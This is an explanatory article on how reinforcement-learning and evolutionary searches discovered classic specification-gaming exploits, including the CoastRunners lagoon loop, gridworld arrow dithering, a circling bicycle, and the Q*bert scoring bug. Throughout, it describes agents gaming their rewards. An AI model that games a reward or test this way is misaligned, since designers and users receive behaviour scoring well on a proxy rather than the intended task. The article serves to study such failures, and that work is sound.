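# How classic specification-gaming exploits were found: random exploration, population search and long training

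## How does a learning agent find a strategy nobody showed it?

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. It turns up wherever a computer searches for high scores by trial and error. Most examples come from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding some outcomes and not others, and from artificial evolution, which breeds programs or simulated bodies from the better scorers of each generation. Standard examples in AI safety include a racing boat that circled for points, a network that triggered a bug in the arcade game Q*bert, hide-and-seek players that rode on boxes, and evolved creatures that drew energy from errors in a physics simulator. These systems found their tricks through fairly simple search mechanics, without anyone demonstrating them.

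### Reward, policy and exploit

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* acts in an *environment*, such as a video game or a simulated room with a robot in it. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and acts, and the environment returns a number called the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, often by assigning a probability to each available action. Modern policies are usually neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. An *episode* is one complete trial, from a starting state to the end of the game or the time limit, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. Training searches for weights that produce a high return.

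A reward is the designer's attempt to express a goal in numbers, and it can fail to capture that goal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article that draws on about 60 collected examples, describes a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

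An *exploit* is the particular unintended strategy, here the flip. In the Lego case, the designer rewarded the wrong thing. Other exploits use a fault in the game or simulator. In another of the article's examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which was possible only because of a fault in the simulated physics. Krakovna and colleagues count both kinds as failures of specification, since the designer chooses the training environment as well as the reward. But they can differ in how easily a search finds them, because a badly chosen reward often gives the agent small rewards from the first episodes, which training can build on, while a bug may give none until the agent has triggered it in full.

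Some exploit almost always exists. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare the reward the designer wrote (the proxy) with one that would express what the designer wants (the true reward). The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic. The proxy gives 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning only the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the second result. They prove that, over the full set of randomised policies, two rewards that rank policies differently are always hackable unless one of them is constant. Their definition assumes nothing about how training moves from policy to policy, so it leaves open whether a given search will find the exploit.

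### Trying actions, and trying whole networks

Policy gradients, a common family of reinforcement-learning methods, train a network, called the policy, by repeating a few steps. The network starts with random weights, so its early actions are close to arbitrary. The program plays a batch of episodes, drawing each action at random according to the policy's current probabilities. For each action, it adds up the reward that came afterwards and compares the sum with a baseline, an estimate of what the policy usually collects from that state. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make actions that did better than the baseline more probable in that state and those that did worse less probable. It plays the next batch with the updated policy.

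Suppose a policy usually collects another 100 points from some position, and in one episode the agent jumps left there and collects 130. *Part 3* of OpenAI's reinforcement learning tutorial defines an action's *advantage* as how much better it is than the policy's average, and the extra 30 points are a rough estimate of that. One episode is weak evidence because the points may have come from something the agent did later, so the method averages over many episodes before updating the weights.

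The calculation doesn't include the designer's intent, so thirty points from a bug strengthen the jump exactly as much as thirty points from good play. It also covers only the actions the agent took, so a move the agent never tried has no term in the sum.

Population search scores whole candidates and ignores single actions. It makes many altered copies of a network, runs each copy for an episode or more, builds the next generation from the highest scorers, and repeats. The candidate can also be the plan of a simulated body, so that limbs and joints vary along with the controller. Genetic algorithms, one branch of the family, keep the top scorers as parents and drop the rest. Evolution strategies, another branch, can blend the results instead. The version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, built at OpenAI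 starts from one set of weights $\theta$, draws $n$ random changes $\epsilon_i$, plays an episode with each changed network, and then moves $\theta$ towards the changes that scored well:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $F_i$ is the return of the $i$-th changed network, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The search can make progress only if some of the changed networks score better than others.

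This blending affects whether an exploit is kept once it is found. Salimans and colleagues replaced raw returns with ranks so that one extreme score could not dominate the update. If one network in a thousand finds a high-scoring exploit, it therefore moves the average only slightly, whereas a genetic algorithm can copy that network outright. A method can be good at finding exploits but poor at keeping them, or the reverse.

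### Noise in the actions, noise in the weights

Both kinds of search need a source of variety. *Action noise* means choosing actions partly at random during an episode. *Parameter noise* means randomly changing the network's weights and then playing a whole episode with the changed network. The formulas in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) differ only in where the noise enters:

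$$\text{action noise: } a_t = \mu(s_t;\theta) + \epsilon_t \qquad\qquad \text{parameter noise: } a_t = \mu(s_t;\theta + \epsilon)$$

The action $a_t$ at step $t$ depends on the state $s_t$ through the network $\mu$. On the left the program draws fresh noise at every step, while on the right it draws noise once, at the start of the episode.

*Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) explains that an agent with action noise will almost certainly act differently when it returns to the same state, while an agent with parameter noise will respond to that state in the same odd way throughout the episode. A walking robot with action noise jitters around its usual gait, but one with parameter noise limps consistently, which gives it a chance of getting somewhere.

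They tested parameter noise on simulated control tasks that give no reward until the agent has made real progress, with five runs per setting. In two of the tasks, swinging a pole upright and driving a car up a hill, a standard algorithm called DDPG found a rewarded state with parameter noise but never with action noise or no noise. The difference was clear, but these were small problems, and results were worse on other tasks. In a sparse running task, the algorithm found the reward but failed to learn from it, and in a task about gathering targets, every setting failed. Parameter noise also fell short on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game known for its rare rewards.

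Wider exploration can also help an agent move past a strange behaviour, as one of their results shows. They trained a simulated two-legged runner with ordinary, frequent rewards. Under the other forms of exploration, it settled on flipping onto its back and wriggling forwards. With parameter noise, it started out the same way but kept exploring and found a better strategy.

Evidence suggests that population search produces a greater variety of behaviours. Salimans and colleagues saw simulated humanoids learn to walk sideways and backwards, gaits they never observed with TRPO, a policy-gradient method. But randomly changing a network's weights does not always produce useful variety. In some Atari games, the altered networks tended to press the same button whatever was on the screen, until the team changed how the networks normalised their inputs.

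### The arithmetic of discovery

Let an exploit have probability $p$ of occurring in any one episode. The chance of missing it $N$ times running is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of meeting it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each episode independently has probability $p$ of finding the strategy, the average wait is $1/p$ episodes. A 95% chance of finding it takes about $3/p$ episodes, because the probability of missing it in all $N$ episodes, $(1-p)^N$, drops to 0.05 when $N$ is roughly $(\ln 20)/p$, and $\ln 20$ is about 3.

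An exploit may need six particular moves in a row, each of which the agent makes with probability 0.1. If only the last move earns a reward, $p$ is $0.1^6$, or one in a million, so the agent needs about a million episodes on average and three million for a 95% chance of finding the exploit. If every move earns a reward and the learner keeps each move once it has found it, each new move takes about 10 episodes on average. All six then take about 60 episodes on average, and 103 are enough for a 95% chance. Even if only the third and sixth moves earn rewards, the average falls from a million episodes to about 2,000.

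A *stepping stone* is an intermediate behaviour that already earns reward and is a small change away from the exploit. Stepping stones let the learner find the necessary steps one at a time, so the short waits for each step add up, whereas without them the small probabilities of the steps multiply.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple version of the hard case. A boat starts in the top left corner of an $N$ by $N$ grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. The only chest is in the bottom right corner, and the boat reaches it only by going right at every step. Random steering succeeds with probability $(1/2)^N$, so it takes $2^N$ episodes on average to reach the chest. For $N=50$ that is about $10^{15}$, or a quadrillion (the paper has "quintillion" by mistake). An agent that goes right wherever it has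 learned how to will reach the chest within 50 episodes.

Learning doesn't help the agent until it first finds the reward. Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014), in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, analysed a chain of states with a single reward at the far end. Until the agent first reaches that end, every episode returns zero, all actions look equally good, and the agent keeps choosing uniformly at random. They add that a similar result holds for policy gradients. The grid with the chest is harder still, because each step to the right carries a small penalty, so the boat learns to stay away from the chest before it ever reaches it.

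The same pattern appears in real tasks. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, gave a simulated robot arm the task of putting an object on a particular shelf and rewarded it only for success. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained for a billion frames without receiving a reward. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. It found ways to put the object on each of the four shelves using a small fraction of those frames. Unlike an ordinary learner, Go-Explore could reset the simulator to any saved moment, and the researchers told it which situations to treat as distinct. Still, the comparison closely resembles the two halves of the six-move example, and Go-Explore is designed to keep what it finds.

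When an agent could play a billion frames without earning a reward, designers usually add smaller rewards along the way to the goal. Ecoffet and colleagues say this is a common cause of reward hacking, their term for an agent maximising its reward through wholly unintended behaviour. The added rewards can lead the agent to an exploit just as easily as to the goal.

The sums above simplify a good deal:

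- They hold $p$ fixed, and training changes it with every update. Take an agent with ten possible actions that follows its best guess 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Any particular action it currently disfavours has a chance of 0.01, and six of those in a row have a chance of one in a million million. Learning to play well can bury an exploit.
- They treat the six moves as independent. If the exploit consists of pressing the same button six times, a single change to the weights may produce all six together, and parameter noise will find it far sooner than the formula suggests.
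- They assume one route. Many different sequences may set off the same bug, which raises $p$.
- They assume that the learner never loses what it has found, although algorithms do forget how to reach places they have visited. Ecoffet and colleagues built their archive for this reason.

The formula therefore gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It can distinguish sixty episodes from a million, but it can't predict the exact episode in which an exploit will appear.

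### The exploration limit

The same arithmetic lies behind the *exploration limit*, the claim that training cannot strengthen a strategy the learner never tries, so rare strategies stay out of reach however much reward they would bring. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner makes an influential version of this argument, which he limits to policy-gradient methods. He argues that the theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms end up with the highest-scoring policy assume more thorough exploration than any real agent will do, since an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. A policy that draws its actions at random gives nearly every sequence of moves some tiny probability, so for such a policy "never tries" has to mean that the strategy is too improbable to turn up in the number of trials available. That version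 of the claim can be tested.

A test on any particular exploit comes down to four questions.

1. What did the search vary? Single actions, a network's weights, a body plan or the behaviour of an opponent each make different strategies likely.
2. How many trials did it have? Published counts come in episodes, frames or generations, and these are not interchangeable. A hundred generations of a thousand candidates, at one episode each, make a hundred thousand episodes.
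3. Which stepping stones paid? A strategy that looks like a one-in-a-million accident may have been the last short step of a well-paid path.
4. How many repeated runs succeeded?

The last number is the one most often missing from anecdotes. Even ten runs are barely enough to distinguish an exploit that some searches reach from one that none has reached yet. If two runs out of ten find an exploit within a million episodes each, the formula puts $p$ at about 2 in 10 million. If none of the ten finds it, $p$ could still be as high as 3 in 10 million, by the same rule that gave $3/p$.

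## How did the CoastRunners boat come to circle for points?

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a short OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei from December 2016, describes what happened when the company trained a reinforcement-learning agent on that score.

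The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players. OpenAI also says the agent scored more than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way, but its post includes no figures to support this.

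### What OpenAI left out

Clark and Amodei wrote almost nothing about the search. They don't name the algorithm, give the exploration settings, or say how many episodes the agent played. They also don't say whether the agent ever finished a race or how many times they repeated the training, so anywhere from one run to all of them may have ended in the lagoon.

Later sources don't fill the gap. *Incident 65* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists only one report of the case, the OpenAI post. Some retellings do describe the search. In one from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, the boat steers chaotically around the track until it eventually finds the lagoon. That may well be right, but OpenAI didn't report it.

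The nearest thing to a clue about the algorithm is OpenAI's *universe-starter-agent* (2016), public code for Universe, the software platform OpenAI was using for its game experiments. OpenAI created the repository five weeks before the post. The code implements A3C, a policy-gradient method that plays many copies of a game in parallel. The boat's agent may have used something similar, but that is a guess.

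### A likely route into the lagoon

We can therefore only infer how the boat came to circle, but the scoring makes one route likely. Each target gives points as soon as the boat hits it. An untrained boat steering more or less at random will hit one sooner or later, and a policy-gradient method would then make the moves that led to the hit more probable. A boat that can hit one target and stays nearby has a fair chance of hitting another. Once it has knocked over all three in the lagoon, it can't score there again until they reappear, so a tendency to keep turning in the same water is rewarded as soon as the first one comes back. After that the agent only has to learn the timing, which can improve gradually because a slightly better circle hits slightly more targets per minute.

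One hit, several hits and a timed loop would then be stepping stones, plausibly close enough together for ordinary action noise to climb.

Alternatively, the agent may have learned to race first, collecting targets along the way, and then drifted into the lagoon and found that it could score more points there. The fires and collisions are only weak evidence that it never became a good racer, because a policy that has stopped racing gets no reward for staying good at it, and OpenAI mentions no penalty for crashing.

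### Did the boat explore too little?

Limited exploration is one possible explanation for the loop. The agent may have found the lagoon early, collected its points, and settled there before it had learned to finish the course. The loop would then be a *local optimum*, a strategy that scores higher than any small variation on it but lower than some very different strategy.

Some odd behaviour does come from too little exploration. The simulated two-legged runner that Plappert and colleagues trained wriggled along on its back until wider exploration led it to a better strategy, which also earned more reward. In CoastRunners, however, finishing the course normally earned less than circling. If OpenAI's comparison is right, an agent that had tried every way of completing the race would still have earned more by circling in the lagoon.

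Limited exploration could still explain why the agent settled on this exploit rather than a more lucrative one, though it can't explain why the agent failed to settle on the intended race. OpenAI never claimed that the loop was the best strategy available. There may have been a richer cluster of targets somewhere else, or a mixed plan, such as circling for most of the time and then heading for the finish line, may have scored more.

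The remedies Clark and Amodei suggest fit this diagnosis because they change what the agent learns from rather than making it explore more widely. They propose learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback on the agent's episodes, and using many similar games to infer a common-sense reward.

### How strongly would a learner prefer the loop?

A higher total score doesn't settle how strongly training pulls towards a strategy. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms *discount* future rewards: for every step of delay they multiply a reward by a factor slightly below 1, so that later points count for less. An invented example shows how much this can matter. (The numbers are made up, and OpenAI published nothing from which to work out the real ones.)

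Suppose a course has 20 targets, one every 20 steps, and then ends. A loop elsewhere pays 3 targets every 50 steps for as long as the boat keeps circling. Over 2,000 steps the course yields 20 targets and the loop yields 120, so the loop wins by six to one. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the values at the start are

$$\text{course: } \sum_{k=1}^{20} 0.99^{20k} \approx 4.4 \qquad\qquad \text{loop: } \sum_{k=1}^{40} 3\times 0.99^{50k} \approx 4.6$$

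The sixfold lead has shrunk to about 4%. A target 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of an immediate one, and a target 400 steps away for less than 0.02, so the fact that the course runs out after 400 steps has little effect on the learner's choice. That choice depends mostly on the number of targets per step over the next hundred steps or so, and the two rates are close, at 0.05 on the course and 0.06 in the loop.

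Small details can then decide whether the loop or the course has the higher value. The loop's sum counts all three targets at the end of each circuit. Spreading them evenly through the circuit would raise its value to about 5.5. Keeping them at the end but slowing the circuit from 50 steps to 52 would lower it to 4.37, just under the course's 4.41, even though the slower loop would still collect 114 targets in 2,000 steps.

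When two strategies score this closely, the order in which the agent learns them matters a lot. An agent that already races well would gain little by switching to the loop, and would score lower until it could circle neatly. Likewise, there is little reason for it to learn the course if it already circles well. Limited exploration could therefore have affected the boat's behavior by determining which of the two high-scoring strategies it learned first.

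Designers often want an agent to look further ahead, but in this example that makes the incentive to loop much stronger. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same course is worth about 16 and the same loop about 51.

### Why loops pay

Published accounts differ on what kind of reward the boat earned for hitting targets. In their DeepMind article, Krakovna and colleagues write that hitting green blocks along the track earned the agent a *shaping reward*, a smaller reward that designers add for progress toward a goal. OpenAI writes that its team used the game's own score unchanged, and mentions no separate reward for finishing. The difference affects what would have fixed the problem.

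In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) set out to teach a simulated bicycle to balance and then ride to a goal a kilometre away. They used Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that learns from its own trials how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. While learning to balance, the bicycle never got further than 7 metres in the first 151 trials. Randløv and Alstrøm averaged their results over 40 separately trained agents and counted an agent as having learned to balance once it stayed up for 1,000 seconds.

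To teach the agent to ride to the goal, they first rewarded it for driving towards the goal and gave no penalty for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected reward on the half of each circle where it was heading towards the goal and lost none on the other half, so every circle added to its total. Unlike the CoastRunners post, the paper makes clear that the designers had added this reward themselves as guidance.

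Klassen (2016) gives a toy version of the problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on reward shaping. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions leading to a goal worth 100 points, and it loses 1 point with each move. If the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth earns 1 point every two moves for as long as the episode lasts. Riding straight to the goal earns 106 points in all, so a bicycle that goes back and forth has the higher score after a little over 200 moves.

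The cure is to take the bonus back when the bicycle retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which might stand for how close the state is to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ has to be the change in potential, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor:

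$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Added up over an episode of $T$ steps, with discounting, the terms in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If every episode ends in a state with zero potential, the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on where the agent started, so the shaping can't change which policy is best. Without discounting, any loop that returns to its starting state earns no net shaping reward. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row still give 3 extra points for a step forward but take 3 away for a step back, so the shuffle again loses 2 points every two moves.

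Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the task. They traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to such rewards.

The CoastRunners score is not based on a potential, because a potential cannot give a net gain for returning to the same state. After one full circuit, the boat is back where it was, with the same three targets standing, but it has gained three targets' worth of points.

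But potential-based shaping preserves a goal only if the rest of the reward already expresses it. The DeepMind article implies that the targets were shaping added to a reward for finishing. In that case, making the target rewards potential-based would have removed the incentive to circle and left finishing as the goal. OpenAI's description suggests instead that the score was the whole reward. The same change would then have made every policy equally good, so someone would also have had to add points for crossing the finish line.

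Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with the potentials as its initial estimates of future reward. This kind of shaping can affect where the agent looks first, and so how soon it finds a good strategy, but it doesn't change how the strategies rank. The targets in CoastRunners probably guided the boat's exploration too, but they also determined which strategy earned the most reward.

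Many designers still use shaping rewards that lack the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which studies a humanoid robot learning to run, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping rewards.

### The boat race in miniature

A year after the OpenAI post, DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) rebuilt the problem as a tiny grid game and gave the training details that the original lacks. In this boat race, the agent should sail clockwise round a track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and loses 1 point for every move. An episode lasts 100 moves. The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that counted its net clockwise progress.

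The agent can repeatedly step off an arrow tile and back onto it. Each pair of moves earns 3 points and loses 2, for a total of about 50 points an episode. Sailing laps as intended earns the same amount.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on this game. A2C is a close relative of the A3C method in OpenAI's starter code. Rainbow learns to predict the reward that each action will lead to, and explores by sometimes choosing an action at random. Each run lasted a million moves, or about 10,000 episodes, with a discount of 0.99. They ran each algorithm 20 times from different random starting points and dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to collect a high reward by moving back and forth on the arrows, and made poor progress round the track.

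Rainbow began by choosing every move at random and cut the share steadily to 1% over the first 900,000 moves. It therefore made roughly 455,000 random moves in each run, so a lack of them wasn't the trouble. However, Leike and colleagues call this an inefficient way to explore a grid, and they needed a lot of tuning before the agents maximised even the visible reward. They report averages over the 15 remaining runs, which show the general tendency but not how many runs had an agent that dithered.

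Unlike in CoastRunners, dithering and laps earn the same total reward in the grid game, and discounting doesn't favour dithering either, so something in the search must have. Dithering is probably easier to find and learn. An agent that has just entered an arrow tile needs only to step back and repeat the move, whereas a lap requires the right move at every point on the track. More exploration might have turned up more laps, but the reward would have given the agent no reason to keep sailing them.

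## How did an evolution strategy find the Q*bert bug?

Q*bert is a 1980s arcade game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the level ends when every cube has changed. Enemies chase the player, who loses a life by touching one or jumping off the edge. In February 2018, three researchers at the University of Freiburg described a neural network that could clear the first level of the Atari home version without starting the second. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score rose to almost a million points.

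In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested whether a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could play Atari games as well as the newer one that Salimans and colleagues had built at OpenAI. They weren't looking for bugs. Their paper reports most of the kinds of detail that OpenAI left out of its account of the boat, including the algorithm, its settings and the score of every run in the main comparison.

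### One generation of the search

The search starts from a single network with about 1.7 million randomly chosen weights. The network receives the last four sampled screen images and takes the joystick action with the highest output. No noise is added to the actions during play, apart from a few idle moves at the start of each episode, so almost all the variety comes from noise added to the weights.

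In each generation the program does the following:

1. It makes 798 altered copies of the current network. For every weight in every copy, it draws a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, multiplies it by a fixed step size $\sigma$, and adds the result.
2. It plays one episode with each copy and records the game score.
3. It ranks the copies by score and discards all but the best 50.
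4. It moves the current network towards a weighted mean of those 50, then throws them away too.

The update in the last step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma\sum_{j=1}^{\mu} w_j\,\epsilon_j$$

Here $\theta_t$ holds the current network's weights, $\epsilon_j$ is the noise that produced the copy in $j$-th place, and $\mu$ is the number of copies that count, here 50. The share $w_j$ that each place receives is

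$$w_j = \frac{\ln(\mu+0.5)-\ln j}{\sum_{k=1}^{\mu}\left[\ln(\mu+0.5)-\ln k\right]}$$

and the 50 shares add up to 1.

The noise is small. *An Evolution Strategy with Progressive Episode Lengths for Playing Games*, a follow-up by Fuks, Awad and colleagues at the same university, reuses the settings and gives $\sigma$ as 0.01. The starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, so a typical change is about a fifth the size of a typical starting weight. Evolution strategies of this kind normally adjust $\sigma$ as they run. The Freiburg team tried this, found that $\sigma$ hardly changed in the time available, and left it fixed.

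### What first place is worth

With $\mu = 50$, the numerator for first place is $\ln 50.5$, or about 3.92, and the denominator is about 47.6, so first place gets 8.2% of the total. Second place gets 6.8%, tenth place 3.4% and fiftieth place 0.02%.

The formula doesn't include scores, so a winning copy gets 8.2% whether it wins by ten points or a million.

Suppose one copy finds a bug by chance and scores a million, while the other 49 survivors score 5,000 each. If shares were proportional to score, the lucky copy would get about 80% and the network would move most of the way towards it. Under ranking, the network moves about 8% of the way. The other 49 copies hardly affect this because, with 1.7 million weights, two random sets of changes are almost exactly at right angles. The next 798 copies are then random variations of a network that may well be unable to trigger the bug, and the lucky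 copy no longer exists.

An exploit has a much better chance if several copies find it in the same generation. Ten copies in the top ten places would have 51% of the total weight, and 50 copies in the top 50, only about 6% of the population, would have all of it. Once an exploit outscores everything else, extra points don't increase its influence on the search, which then depends on how many nearby networks can also perform it.

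OpenAI's strategy spreads the credit even more thinly, across all 798 copies. Credit rises in equal steps with rank, so by a similar calculation the top-ranked copy gets about 0.25% of it.

### How many trials it had

Each run used 400 processors for 10 hours. One processor scored the current network and the other 399 each tested two copies per generation, for a total of 798. Chrabaszcz and colleagues label this budget "5 hours" because 800 processors would have taken half as long. They also saved the network after a fifth of the budget, or after a billion frames if that came sooner. They trained three networks per game with their own strategy and three with their reconstruction of OpenAI's.

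The paper doesn't give a separate episode count for each game, so the number for Q*bert has to be estimated. The team writes that there was time for "up to thousands" of updates, and a thousand updates come to 798,000 episodes. A Q*bert run therefore probably had between one million and a few million episodes. This estimate is at least compatible with the computing time, since 4,000 processor-hours allow 18 seconds per episode at a thousand updates and 3.6 seconds at five thousand.

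Some of the experiment's other settings made odd strategies easier to reach. An episode could last 25,000 steps and continued after the agent lost a life, to allow strategies that span several lives. The team also left rewards unclipped. Many reinforcement-learning systems cut large rewards down to a fixed maximum, so a rare, large reward counts no more than a routine one. Without clipping, the best Space Invaders network learned to hit the mother ship, an occasional high-value target, every time it appeared. In Alien, the network went for an item that made it invincible and then waited where new enemies emerged, collecting points for each one, though it couldn't detect when the invincibility ran out.

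### One run in three

The table gives the average Q*bert score over 30 evaluation games for each trained network.

| Search | Shorter budget | Longer budget |
|---|---|---|
| Freiburg's strategy | 8,000; 6,625; 5,850 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |
| OpenAI's strategy, rebuilt at Freiburg | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 |

The team sorted the runs by score at each budget, so the first score on the left and the first score on the right may come from different runs.

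Only one of the twelve averages could include a million-point game. All six networks at the shorter budget and OpenAI's three at the longer budget had a standard deviation of zero, so each scored the same in all 30 test games, and none of them triggered the bug. Two of the three Freiburg networks at the longer budget had standard deviations of about 6 and 4,094 points, but a single million-point game among 30 would have produced a standard deviation of well over 100,000.

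The average of 263,242 doesn't describe a typical game either. The winning network triggered the bug in 8 of its 30 evaluations, at close to a million points each, and scored low in the other 22. The same count appears in the instructions for the team's code, of which liorfuks, in *meta_pop*, keeps a public copy: they tell the user to rerun the network until the bug shows up. Eight games at 970,000 points and 22 at 6,500 would average

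$$\frac{8\times 970{,}000 + 22\times 6{,}500}{30} \approx 263{,}400$$

They would also have a standard deviation of about 433,000, which matches the figure the team reports. The paper doesn't list individual games, so the two scores are estimates chosen to fit its reported figures, but very different scores would be unlikely to fit.

All 30 games used identical weights and differed only in how many idle moves, up to 30, the program made before the network began playing. For most of the trained networks, the idle moves did not affect the score, but this one scored either a few thousand points or a million depending on them, which suggests that the bug requires precise timing.

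The exploit may have stayed unreliable because the search scores each copy on a single episode. A copy that triggers the bug every time and one that triggers it one time in four look equally good in a generation where both succeed, so the reliable copy has an advantage only because it succeeds more often. If the altered copies of the final network had triggered the bug as often as the network itself, about 213 of the 798 would have done so in each generation, more than four times the number needed to fill all 50 places. The ranking among those 50 would then have depended on small differences between scores near a million.

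### The bug and the baiting loop

The same search found another way to exploit the game. In the team's first description of it, the agent gathers some points, then stops trying to finish the level and baits an enemy instead. It waits until the enemy is beside it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life, but the kill earns enough points for a new one, and the agent repeats the process.

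Chrabaszcz and colleagues correct part of this in the version published later in 2018. The agent doesn't have to earn the life back, because the game fails to count the jump as a death, for a reason they couldn't identify. They also say this bug was already known. They don't say which run produced the loop or how much it scored.

The correction makes the loop easier to explain. An untrained network will often fall off the pyramid, and eventually it will do so with an enemy next to it. If the jump doesn't use up a life, even the first success is a net gain, and each further success adds the same amount. Otherwise, the strategy would help only an agent that had collected enough points to replace the lost life. The CoastRunners agent probably found its lagoon in a similar way.

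Ordinary reinforcement learning can also lead to exploits like this. *Trial without Error* (2017), a paper on preventing catastrophic mistakes during training, describes a "Score Exploit" in the Atari game Road Runner. Agents learn to get killed at a precise moment on the first level so that they repeat part of it. They score more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

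The blinking-platform bug gives no points until it happens in full, but the game rewards most of the steps leading to it. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) classes Q*bert as a dense-reward game, one that gives points frequently, so a search can use the score to learn to change cubes, avoid enemies and eventually clear the level. The only unrewarded condition is the last one, that the agent clear the level in one of the particular ways that set off the bug.

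In the AtariAge forum thread *AI beats Qbert in all new way* (LS650, 2018), a player called ChildOfCv suggested what that condition might be. He points out that the console stores the countdown that ends a level right next to the horizontal positions of the falling objects. In the recorded game, the level ended with the player in the bottom row and Coily, the purple enemy, just above. Another known glitch sometimes makes Coily move two spaces instead of one. If it carried Coily past the bottom row, the game would keep writing Coily's position over the countdown, which would never reach zero. ChildOfCv hadn't tested this and called it just a theory. It would explain the sensitivity to timing, since a few idle moves at the start could change where Coily stood at the end.

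If the theory is roughly right, the search needed many games that cleared the first level and ended in different positions, rather than one long, exact sequence of moves found from scratch. If half of the copies (399) could clear the level, and one such ending in a thousand set off the bug, some copy would trigger it about every two or three generations. Five of the six longer runs ended without it, so either the real rate must have been lower or the search must have failed to retain the bug most of the times it was found. Copies of the same network also tend to play alike, so 399 cleared levels may contain only a handful of distinct endings.

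Letting episodes continue after a death may have helped the search find the bug. In another comment in the thread, a sceptical player called Atariboy describes the agent in the video losing three lives in quick succession by jumping off the bottom row, then clearing the level on its last life. If those deaths helped set up the timing, a search that ended each episode at the first death couldn't have found this route.

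Atariboy suspected a fault in the emulator, the software that imitates the console. That now looks unlikely, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues link to a video of the bug on an original Atari console, and another forum member recalled once seeing the blinking mode on real hardware, though he didn't know how he had triggered it. The fault seems to be in the home version of the game. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, as saying that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right". He didn't know the home version's code, but he doubted that the arcade machine would do the same.

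### Where the same search got stuck

In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine with a limited supply of oxygen. Most runs of both evolution strategies settled on diving to the sea floor and shooting left and right, which occasionally hits an enemy, but the agent soon runs out of air and dies. In Enduro, a driving game, most runs learned to accelerate down the middle of the road and bounce off any car in the way. After the longer budget, the three Freiburg networks averaged 2,850, 1,203 and 947 points in Seaquest, and between 69 and 87 in Enduro.

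Chrabaszcz and colleagues call these strategies local optima that are easy to reach. They think the strategies are hard to leave because both score far better than random play. In Seaquest, a small change that sends the submarine upwards probably leaves it less time to shoot and earns nothing unless it reaches the surface before the air runs out. The search would rank such a copy below its neighbours and discard it. The method that found the obscure Q*bert bug therefore failed to learn that the submarine in Seaquest needs air, which a human player would learn in minutes.

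Fuks and colleagues repeated the strategy five times per game with the same 10-hour budget. Average scores ranged from 1,200 to 3,128 in Seaquest and from 25 to 122 in Enduro. These ranges are much the same as before, so those three runs weren't just unlucky.

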